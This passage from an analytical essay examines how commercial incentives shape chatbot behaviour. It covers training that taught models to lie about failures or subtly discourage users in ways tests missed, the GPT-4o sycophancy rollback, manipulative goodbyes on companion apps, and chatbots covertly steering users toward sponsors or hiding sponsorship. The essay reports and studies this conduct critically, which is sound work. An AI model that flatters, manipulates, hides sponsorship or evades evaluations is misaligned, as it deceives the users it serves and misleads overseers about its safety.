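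The researchers' safeguards helped only partly. Adding standard safety examples did little to reduce the bad advice, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the model from lying about failures, but the model learned to discourage the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. That is harder to detect than a lie, because a good travel agent might ask the same thing.

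Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the change. When only 2 percent of the therapy users rewarded bad advice, the trained model scored about the same as the original. The added safety examples improved some scores without fixing the behaviour, so a developer relying on these tests could have concluded the model was safe.

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad replies, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would reward them. They also concede that the smoking setting was unrealistic. But larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family developed the same problems, so the results do not depend on one model. Training also found the harmful strategy when only a small minority of users rewarded it, so the problem could arise even if most real users would not.

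### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with real customers. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed ChatGPT's memory and added more recent training data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes they together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". This is like raising *w* in the business plan example.

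Before OpenAI released the new version, its automatic tests looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. Users also seemed to like the new model in a small A/B test, which measured their ratings, which of two replies they preferred and how they used ChatGPT. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

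By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

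Poor measurement clearly contributed, since OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. Commercial pressure probably did too. A company that wanted a popular product would track ratings and usage, and OpenAI trusted these over its testers' doubts. But there is no sign that it wanted a flattering model. Its published guidelines discouraged sycophancy, and it withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, whereas Amazon kept its old Prime pages for years after staff had reported the problem. However, most of what is known about GPT-4o comes from OpenAI's own explanation, while the evidence about Amazon includes internal documents from a lawsuit.

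In August 2025 OpenAI also said that it does not judge ChatGPT's success by time spent or clicks. This policy would not have prevented the April failure, which came partly from training on ratings.

Most sycophancy may not begin with user ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models at each stage of training. On average, the models were about as sycophantic after learning from example answers as they were at the end of training. The later stage, which trains on preferences between replies, increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. A developer can therefore produce a flattering chatbot by choosing flattering examples for it to imitate. The study doesn't rule out user ratings as a cause in the GPT-4o case, because it did not test training on the clicks of ordinary ChatGPT users.

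### How sycophantic chatbots are now

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four chatbots through both the ordinary consumer website and the API, the interface software developers use to send requests to a model. Most earlier researchers had used only APIs.

Klem and Peters took their questions from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. For 1,000 posts whose writers other Reddit users had judged to be at fault, they checked whether the chatbot reassured the writer, softened its criticism or accepted the writer's version of events. They also presented 1,000 other quarrels from both sides and counted how often the chatbot told each party that they had done nothing wrong. The table combines all four behaviours.

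| Chatbot | Sycophantic on the consumer website | Sycophantic through the API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

Three of the four chatbots were more sycophantic on their public websites than through the API. Companies often add instructions on the website to make a chatbot warm and supportive, which might explain the difference, but Klem and Peters could not test this. DeepSeek was the exception, mainly because it took both sides in 82 percent of quarrels through the API and in only 43 percent on the website.

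The totals somewhat overstate the problem because reassurance and gentle criticism can be good manners, though taking both sides is harder to excuse. The test covers only personal quarrels, but chatbots can also back down on facts. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports a study by UNESCO and University College London in which popular models quickly abandoned established climate science when users disagreed.

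Researchers disagree about whether customers want chatbots to flatter them. A paper in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues, summarised in Lee's *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (2026), found that 11 models approved of users' actions 49 percentage points more often than people did. In an experiment with 2,405 participants, one conversation with a flattering chatbot left people surer that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were keener to use it again, which gives a company a commercial reason to keep it flattering.

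In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and then some of them discussed the decision with a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who used the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who did not. The chatbot's information seems to have mattered more than its bias.

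Some participants received a more sycophantic version, which left them about as far apart as if they had used no chatbot. They found this version slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, although that last difference could be due to chance. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models. All were sycophantic, but they had not become more so since 2024.

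The two experiments' results may be compatible. Someone who has just had a quarrel probably wants reassurance more than someone choosing investments does. Cheng and colleagues also compared their flattering chatbot with one that pushed back, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was already quite flattering. Perhaps people like about as much flattery as they now get. If so, market selection would keep chatbots sycophantic without making them steadily more so.

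Evidence on the trend is mixed, though. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes a Stanford study in which sycophancy was one of only three known weaknesses that had grown in newer models. Conlon and Schwardmann tested the 102 models through APIs, so they would have missed any increase caused by the instructions that consumer websites give the models. Average preferences are also a poor guide to a susceptible minority, and Williams and colleagues' model identified such a minority even when it was 2 percent of users.

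### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

On a companion app, people talk to an AI character that acts as a friend, romantic partner or confidant. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that the companion apps Chai and Replika have millions of active users, and that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion. The apps make money mainly from subscriptions, extra purchases and advertisements, so the companies behind them have a reason to keep people talking.

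Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues found in an earlier study that AI companions reduce loneliness, mainly because users feel heard. Their data include 314 people who talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. A week is too short to show whether the benefit lasts or whether people start to neglect their friends.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user wants to stop chatting. They held 200 short conversations on each app, with GPT-4o writing the user's messages. After four exchanges, the user said something like "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the reply.

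On five of the apps, 37.4 percent of the replies to users' goodbyes were manipulative by the researchers' definition. The rates were 59 percent on PolyBuzz, 57 on Talkie, 31 on Replika, 26.5 on Character.ai and 13.5 on Chai. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies.

The most common tactic, in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the companion, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss or described physically holding the user back, and a few ignored the goodbye. This definition of manipulation is broad, since a human friend might well say "You're leaving already?" without meaning to manipulate.

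The researchers tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages, and participants could leave at once or continue for up to 10 more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how much it would make them want to stop using the app.

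| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Wish to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
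| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five messages kept people chatting longer. De Freitas and colleagues stress that people sent up to 14 times more messages, but even the most effective message kept them for only 82 extra seconds. The effect could matter more on a real app that uses such messages every night.

Curiosity kept people talking after the promise of "one more thing", and anger led them to write more in response to all five tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had carried on, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, and one reassured Jessie before going.

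The clingy and coercive messages made people much more likely to want to leave the app and criticise it to others, which gives companies good reason to avoid them. But the promise of "one more thing" kept people longest and provoked no more resentment than a neutral farewell. An A/B test would favour it whether the company measured time spent or cancellations. Luguri and Strahilevitz's mild sign-up page had the same advantage. Users may resist better if they recognise the trick. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) reports that people who thought a message was manipulative were less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity.

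The audit cannot show whether anyone designed these replies. A company might have written instructions for them or rewarded longer conversations in training, but a model could also learn clinginess from fiction. On Character.ai, users create the characters, and the researchers chose from the popular ones. Characters that begged users to stay may therefore have been included partly because users kept returning to them.

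### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI's service, Character.ai, let people talk to millions of characters. When De Freitas and colleagues studied the service, it sold premium extras but showed no advertisements. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to license the company's technology, according to AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process, Proposes to Sell Some Assets to Disney* (2026).

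Families sued Character.AI over harm to teenagers. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, describes the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old Florida boy who took his own life in 2024 after a romantic relationship with one of the company's characters. In early 2026 Character.AI settled several lawsuits accusing it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the company still faces private lawsuits and investigations by US states and foreign regulators.

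The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It estimated its assets and its debts at $50 million to $100 million each. Smirks and Pangs, a newly formed company backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors, made an opening bid of $10 million for the app. Rijo (2026) noted in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the deal depended on transferring users' conversations without asking users for consent again. Forty-two state attorneys general objected, saying the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors.

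Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, partly for a licence to some of Character.ai's technology and other intellectual property. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that the service will continue and that the buyer will not receive accounts or data belonging to users under 18. The sale still needs court approval.

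The bankruptcy is weak evidence that the market punished a harmful product. Character.AI used manipulative farewells less than half as often as PolyBuzz or Talkie. Lawsuits may have contributed to its failure, but so may ordinary business problems. De Freitas and colleagues note that people spend as long on companion apps as on games but often abandon them eventually. Every reply also uses computing power that the company must pay for, so it loses money on someone who chats for hours without paying or seeing advertisements. The winning bid works out at about $1.50 per American account. Even if the lawsuits lowered the bid, this suggests that heavy use had not made the users very profitable.

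Other companies may still learn from the failure to avoid products that attract such lawsuits, or at least to keep children off them. But it also gives them a reason to make more money from people's attention, such as through advertising. Some of Character.AI's owners may have done well despite the bankruptcy. Google paid the company $2.7 billion, and two years later the company had at most $100 million in assets. Some of the difference probably went to the owners.

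Alchian argued that unprofitable firms disappear and others copy the survivors. In this case, the firm failed but found a buyer for its app. If the court approves the sale, the same app will continue under an owner with more than $32 million to earn back.

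## Advertising inside AI shopping assistants

General-purpose chatbots, like companion apps, can lose money on people who don't pay. Advertising is an obvious way to cover the cost, especially since people often ask a chatbot for advice just before they buy something. A company can show an advertisement beside the advice or let the sponsor influence the advice itself. The second option could be much more lucrative and is much harder for users to notice.

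### How advertisements reached ChatGPT

Microsoft was already showing advertisements in its Bing chatbot when *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studied how people react to them. Google added advertisements to AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries, on desktop computers in May 2025 and in eleven more countries by December, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). OpenAI waited longer to add advertisements, and in 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called combining advertising with AI "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort" (Deda, 2026, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*).

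OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), they appear to adults on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost plan, while more expensive plans have none. Free users can turn the advertisements off in exchange for fewer messages a day. By the end of August, OpenAI was selling advertising in ChatGPT across much of the world, including Britain, Brazil, Japan, India and continental Europe.

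OpenAI chooses which advertisements to show in ChatGPT based on the conversation, the user's past chats and the advertisements the user has responded to before. Someone asking about recipes might see an advertisement for a meal kit. Advertisements are labelled "sponsored" and appear separately from the answer. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites an outside audit that confirmed ChatGPT puts advertisements below its replies.

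OpenAI also promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers cannot read people's chats. It says it will not show ads to users it believes are under 18, or near topics such as health and politics. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Have Begun Showing Up For Logged-Out Users* reports that people without an account now see ads, and OpenAI presumably knows less about their ages.

SE Ranking tested 50,006 commercial questions and got an advertisement on about one in four, though one in seven of those advertisements didn't match the question's topic. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that another team of researchers used 91 simulated accounts and found that ChatGPT showed advertisements more often to lower-income users.

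OpenAI announced on 31 August that its advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). The rate reached $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). These figures project recent sales over a full year, so a busy shopping week inflates them.

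Even at the higher rate, advertising would be only about 6 percent of OpenAI's revenue, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts at about $50 billion a year. So OpenAI has much more to lose from disappointing its subscribers than from disappointing its advertisers. But its revenue had not grown for two months and its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its projections, so it has a reason to want more advertising revenue.

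Anthropic has promoted its chatbot, Claude, as ad-free. In *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, Forrester expects this to be temporary, reasoning that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman also changed his mind about ads.

Anyone can check where ChatGPT puts its advertisements, but checking that the advertisements don't affect its answers is harder, because a user sees only one answer and doesn't know what ChatGPT would have written without advertisers.

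### An experiment with sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how much a company could gain by allowing sponsorship in AI conversations. After publicly registering their predictions, the researchers ran two experiments in January and February 2026 with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495, with an average price of $7.40. The researchers secretly and randomly designated one in five of the books as sponsored.

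Some participants used an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books at the top of the results. The others talked to a chatbot, which ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. One version of the chatbot displayed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. Another had instructions to persuade people to choose a sponsored book. A third had the same instructions, but the researchers warned participants about the promotion and labelled the sponsored books. The last had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

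| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. Replacing a search engine with a chatbot did not by itself significantly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but that share more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade them.

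The researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were actually sponsored, or zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Only 22.3 percent of people noticed any bias in the openly persuasive chatbot, so most scored zero, but those who did notice were right about the books 80 percent of the time.

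The chatbots praised sponsored books lavishly and explained why they suited the particular reader, but rarely made things up. They also raised doubts about the other books or described them briefly and flatly, and these two tactics best predicted whether someone chose a sponsored book. This is only a correlation, because the models chose which tactics to use in each conversation. But it suggests that a chatbot can sell a book largely by describing the alternatives without enthusiasm, which is very hard for a customer to spot.

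*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and Calvano, 2024) had also found, in an earlier experiment, that chatbots could shift people's choices. Salvi and colleagues' experiment is closer to real shopping because it used a large catalogue and current models.

The models tried to persuade people because the researchers told them to. Without that instruction, the models described sponsored and unsponsored books in much the same way. The experiment therefore measures what chatbots can do for a sponsor when instructed, and it is not evidence that ChatGPT tries to persuade people for sponsors. ChatGPT's separate advertisements are more like the experiment's neutral chatbot, which had little effect.

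The results show why a shop would be tempted to instruct its chatbot to persuade customers. Suppose the shop earns $1 whenever a customer chooses a sponsored book. It would earn about $27 from 100 customers with the neutral chatbot and about $61 with the persuasive one, which differs only by a few sentences of instructions. The shop might not detect a problem from satisfaction scores, since people rated all versions of the chatbot above the search engine.

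### Whether the readers lost out

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, depending on the version, and the differences between versions could be due to chance. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share keeping their book fell by 1.2 percentage points among people who had used the search engine, a drop that could also be due to chance. It fell by 3.2 points among those who had used the neutral chatbot and by about 5 points for each of the persuasive chatbots.

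If 35 percent of people kept their book at first, a fall of 5 points means that about one in seven of them changed their mind after learning how the chatbot had sold it to them, while the rest still wanted it. This weakens the claim that the chatbot harmed its customers, because if it had talked people into books they didn't care for, more of them should have taken the dollar once they knew.

Some of the people who switched may also have been annoyed at the trick, without liking the book any less. People who had seen the labels already knew which books were sponsored, yet they switched about as often as people who had not seen them.

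But the test could easily miss a loss, because it compared the book with a dollar rather than with the other books the chatbot had steered people away from. If a reader would have chosen a novel worth $4 to her, but the chatbot talked her into one worth $2, she would be $2 worse off. She would still keep the book both times, because $2 is more than $1. To detect this loss, the researchers would have had to let people swap their book for another one after the explanation.

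The experiment's design also made the sponsored recommendations unlikely to harm participants. The chatbot recommended books from the five that best matched the reader's request, and sponsorship was assigned at random, so a sponsored book was on average as suitable as the rest. A real sponsor may pay for promotion because its product is overpriced or does not sell well on its merits. The stakes were also low, since around two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to the book they had just chosen. It is uncertain how they would have behaved when choosing a mortgage or a laptop.

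There is a stronger case that this advertising manipulates shoppers than that it harms them. When a chatbot casts doubt on a book because nobody has paid to promote it, the shopper takes this as a judgement about the book. The tactic depends on the shopper not knowing the real reason, even if they end up enjoying a sponsored book instead.

### When the sponsored product is worse

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested cases in which serving the sponsor would clearly leave the user worse off. The April version, which they revised in August, covers 23 models. In the main scenario, a chatbot helping someone book a flight has instructions to favour certain airlines, whose flights cost almost twice as much as the alternative.

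Most models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83 percent of the time. Models recommended it less often when the user's job and circumstances suggested poverty, but even then only Gemini 3 Pro (0 percent) and Claude 4.5 Opus (27 percent) were below 30 percent. When the user had only enough money for the cheaper ticket, the models still recommended the expensive one 21 percent of the time on average.

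Wu and colleagues also varied the user's wealth and the sponsor's commission, and fitted a formula to each model's recommendations:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra cost / user's wealth) + γ × commission

The log-odds rise as the recommendation becomes more likely. α is the model's general tendency to favour the sponsor, β is the weight it gives to the cost to the user, and γ is the weight it gives to the company's income. Suppose the sponsored flight costs $800 and the alternative $400. The extra $400 is a tenth of the wealth of someone with $4,000 but a hundredth for someone with $40,000, so a model with a high β will be less likely to recommend the sponsored flight to the first person.

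For most models α was high and β was positive, but γ was often close to zero. They favoured sponsors, but the size of the commission made little difference. This looks more like following a vague instruction than pursuing profit, although models that almost always recommended the sponsor could hardly do so more often when the commission rose. Models whose training rewards sales could behave quite differently.

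In another scenario, the user asked for a particular flight and the chatbot could suggest a sponsored one instead. In another, the user wanted help with a maths problem and the chatbot could advertise a study service. In the most serious scenario, a user in financial trouble asked for advice and the chatbot had instructions to promote payday lenders when necessary for the user's benefit.

| Model | Left out that the flight it brought up was sponsored | Advertised a study service | Recommended a payday lender |
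|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 95–100% | 25% | 0–1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65–74% | 39% | Over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 81–99% | 0% | Over 60% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 35–38% | 47% | Over 60% |

No model was best at everything. Claude almost never recommended the lenders, but it was the worst of the four at revealing sponsorship. Grok was the most open about it, yet brought up the sponsored flight every time. All the models solved the maths problem, so none withheld help to sell the study service. The researchers found no false statements about the flights.

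Some of these results may look worse than they are. A payday loan can help someone who has no other way to borrow, as Morse's study of natural disasters found, and a traveller might prefer the more expensive flight for reasons other than price. But a chatbot that recommends payday lenders to most people in financial trouble is probably not considering each person's situation.

The large differences between models seem to conflict with Salvi and colleagues' finding that all five models were about equally persuasive. The difference in instructions probably explains this. Salvi and colleagues told the models to persuade people, and all of them complied. Wu and colleagues' instructions left more to the model's judgement, so each company's training made more difference.

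Telling a model to put the customer first does not reliably solve the problem. When Wu and colleagues instructed the models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended the sponsor less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more, often over 90 percent of the time. A shop that adds this instruction without testing its effect could make the problem worse.

Users can also protect themselves to some extent. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the flight test on twelve models, ten of them open-source, and had the user add a short request to the question. The best request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in the open-source models and to zero in the two OpenAI models. But only someone who suspects that the chatbot has a sponsor would think to do this, so naive customers would go on paying for the expensive flight.

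### Drug advertisements that nobody told the model to promote

A model can favour a sponsor without being told to. For the study *Ad-verse Effects* (The Lancet Digital Health, 11 November 2026), Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave 12 models 33 medical cases written by doctors. They sometimes put a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement just before the case. Shryock (2026) summarises the study in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*.

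The models chose the advertised drug in 35 percent of responses without the advertisement and 47.6 percent with it. In four cases, models went from never choosing the drug to always choosing it. When they explained their choice in their own words, they mentioned the advertisement only 30 percent of the time.

The advertisements mostly changed which of several suitable drugs a model preferred and did not clearly increase recommendations of poor treatments. A patient might therefore be no worse off medically, though the study did not include patients or drug prices. Omar pointed out that the influence is easy to miss because the answers still look reasonable. The case was similar for the unsponsored books in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, where no single recommendation would have looked wrong.

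The label did not help here because the *model* was reading the advertisement. An advertisement in the text a model works from can influence its answer even if the company never intended it to. OpenAI's promise of independent answers therefore depends on keeping advertisements out of that text, and showing them in a separate box on the screen does not prove that OpenAI does so.

Advertisements can also come from outside the chatbot company. An AI agent, which takes actions such as searching or buying for the user, often gets its information from other companies' servers. Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 such servers in November 2026 and found signs of advertising on 579 of them, or 0.57 percent. Only 9.3 percent of the advertisements had an explicit sponsored label, and about two-thirds of the links hid their destination. Such advertising is rare so far, and many of the advertisements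 were just links that earn the server's operator a commission. But the user sees these advertisements only through the agent's answer, so a label reaches the user only if the agent's model includes it.

### Comparison with ordinary advertising

Most advertising seems to have little effect. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (2021), the economists Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman studied 288 consumer brands and found that doubling television advertising would raise a typical brand's sales by only about 1 percent. For more than 80 percent of the brands, the last dollar spent on advertising brought in less than a dollar of profit.

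The chatbot and television studies measured different things, so the chatbot's raising the share of people choosing sponsored books from 27 to 61 percent does not show that it is far more powerful than television advertising. People watching a television advertisement are usually not shopping, and they may have forgotten it by the time they are. In Salvi and colleagues' study, participants had to choose a book within minutes, and the researchers had asked them not to look up the books elsewhere. The television study measured a brand's total sales in the real market, where rivals also advertise and people can decide to buy nothing.

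The search engine in the book experiment is a fairer comparison, because those participants faced the same choice. Putting sponsored books first in its results had almost no effect, which fits the economists' finding that ordinary advertising is weak. The persuasive chatbot is like a salesperson the customer mistakes for an impartial adviser. People have long known that shop assistants may earn a commission, and they may learn to be equally wary of chatbots. The book experiment covered only one purchase per person, so it cannot show how quickly this would happen.

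### Whether disclosure can work

Regulators usually respond to hidden advertising by requiring a label. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, labels and a warning together lowered the share of people choosing sponsored books from 61.2 to 55.5 percent. That difference could be due to chance, but the sample was only planned to be large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points, so the labels and warning may have a small effect. They clearly did not bring the share back close to 27 percent.

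Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed which books were sponsored without connecting this to the chatbot's arguments. A label on a book discloses that someone paid to promote it, but not that the chatbot is also playing down the other four. The results fit less well with the explanation that people saw the labels and didn't mind, since a sponsored book can be a good one. The detection score was still only 35 percent, and people who had seen the labels reacted to the final explanation as strongly as everyone else.

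Tang and colleagues' study *Ads that Talk Back* suggests that many people would not notice an advertising label. In the study, 179 people used a chatbot that showed no advertisements, included unlabelled advertisements in its answers, or included labelled ones. Even with a disclosure on the page, about half of the participants did not notice any advertisements. Few people clicked on the disclosure, and several asked the chatbot about the advertising instead.

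Participants found the chatbot with unlabelled advertisements more credible and helpful than the chatbot without advertisements. When the advertisements were labelled, they found it less trustworthy and more intrusive. A company that compared these versions by user ratings would drop the label, much as user ratings at OpenAI once favoured a flattering model. Companies are therefore unlikely to keep prominent labels voluntarily if advertisements are part of the answer.

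Labels should work better when the advertisement is separate, as it is in ChatGPT, because the user can ignore it and still have an answer that nobody paid for. Users seem to prefer this arrangement. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 18,000 judgements of answers that differed only in where the advertisement appeared. When the advertisement was labelled, people's preferences shifted towards having it at the end. They also tended to dislike the positions where advertisements were easiest to see, but a company that wants more clicks will be tempted to move them up the page.

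The important rule is therefore that sponsors must not affect the answer, which labeling ads cannot ensure. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of users' trust and that few people dismissed the ads. This is weak evidence that the answers are independent of sponsors, because most participants in the book experiment did not notice even when the chatbot was strongly promoting a sponsor's products.

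Omar and colleagues recommend testing AI systems with and without promotional content to see whether the answers change. Outsiders could run a similar test on ChatGPT, since free users can turn advertisements off. They could ask the same few thousand shopping questions from accounts with advertisements on and off, and count how often each answer recommends a company that advertises. They would need to repeat each question many times because answers vary by chance. They would still miss any favouritism that OpenAI had built into the model for everyone, which they could find only by seeing the model's instructions and training data.

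## Language models trained to sell

Salvi and colleagues instructed their models to push sponsored books, but a company could make a chatbot manipulative without such instructions by training it on the sales pitches that work best. If those pitches are false or manipulative, the model will learn to write more like them. Hendrycks expects competition to favour such systems. Several research groups have now tried this kind of training on a small scale.

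### Training on the winning pitch

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used a four-step process to train two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to sell electronics listed on Amazon. "Moloch" is a nickname for competition that leaves everyone worse off.

1. The model read a product description and wrote two short sales pitches. Its instructions were to encourage customers to buy while staying true to the description.
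2. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 customers with different biographies, one of them Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each customer read both pitches and chose one to buy from.
3. The researchers kept the pitch that most customers preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it, and threw the other away.
4. After doing this for 1,024 products, they trained the model to imitate the winners.

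In a variant, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments on the pitches. El and Zou then had each trained model compete with its untrained version on 1,024 new products. They asked GPT-4o whether each pitch was likely to count as an unfair or deceptive practice, the standard in US consumer law.

| Model and training | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading pitches before training | Misleading pitches after training |
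|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, winning pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, winning pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the case's material. After training on winning pitches, the model praised the case's "high-quality materials". The version that had also learned from comments said the case was silicone, which the product description did not say.

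### How much more the models deceived

The paper's abstract combines results from two training methods when it reports that a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing. Llama gained 6.3 points when it trained on winning pitches alone, and its deception rose by 5.7 percent. Adding the comments produced the 14.0 percent rise, with a gain of 5.9 points. The "sales" figure is how far the trained model's share of the contests exceeded half. It does not measure growth in sales, since every simulated customer had to buy one of the two products.

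The 14.0 percent increase is relative. Misleading pitches rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of the total, or about three more in every thousand. Qwen's 57 percent rise amounts to about five more in every thousand.

Differences this small could easily be due to chance. El and Zou ran GPT-4o's check three times. It flagged 18, 26 and 26 of the untrained Llama's pitches, and 28, 26 and 26 after training with comments, so nearly all of the rise comes from the low first count of 18. They also repeated the experiment with customers described by age, income and education instead of a biography. The untrained Qwen was given no information about its customers, yet its rate of misleading pitches was 0.91 percent in one experiment and 1.17 percent in the other, a difference of 29 percent without any training.

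The repeat does contain stronger evidence of a problem. After Llama was trained with comments, its share of misleading pitches rose from 2.44 to 3.58 percent, and the share was higher in all three checks of the trained model than in any check of the untrained one. But Qwen, trained the same way, won 57.8 percent of its contests while its share of misleading pitches rose only from 1.17 to 1.24 percent.

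These results do not support the claim that selling better requires deception. Even if each of Llama's extra misleading pitches had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would explain only 0.3 of its 5.9-point gain in the first experiment and 1.1 of its 7.1-point gain in the second. The models must have improved mainly by other means, such as livelier writing or vague praise that GPT-4o did not flag. Qwen's results in the first experiment also suggest that training on sales can increase deception without increasing sales.

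El and Zou ran similar tests with election speeches and social media posts. In the social media test, Qwen got more likes, and the share of its posts with an invented figure (a number not found in the news article) rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. Llama also got more likes, but its share of such posts fell from 7.78 percent to 6.64 or 5.53 percent, depending on the method.

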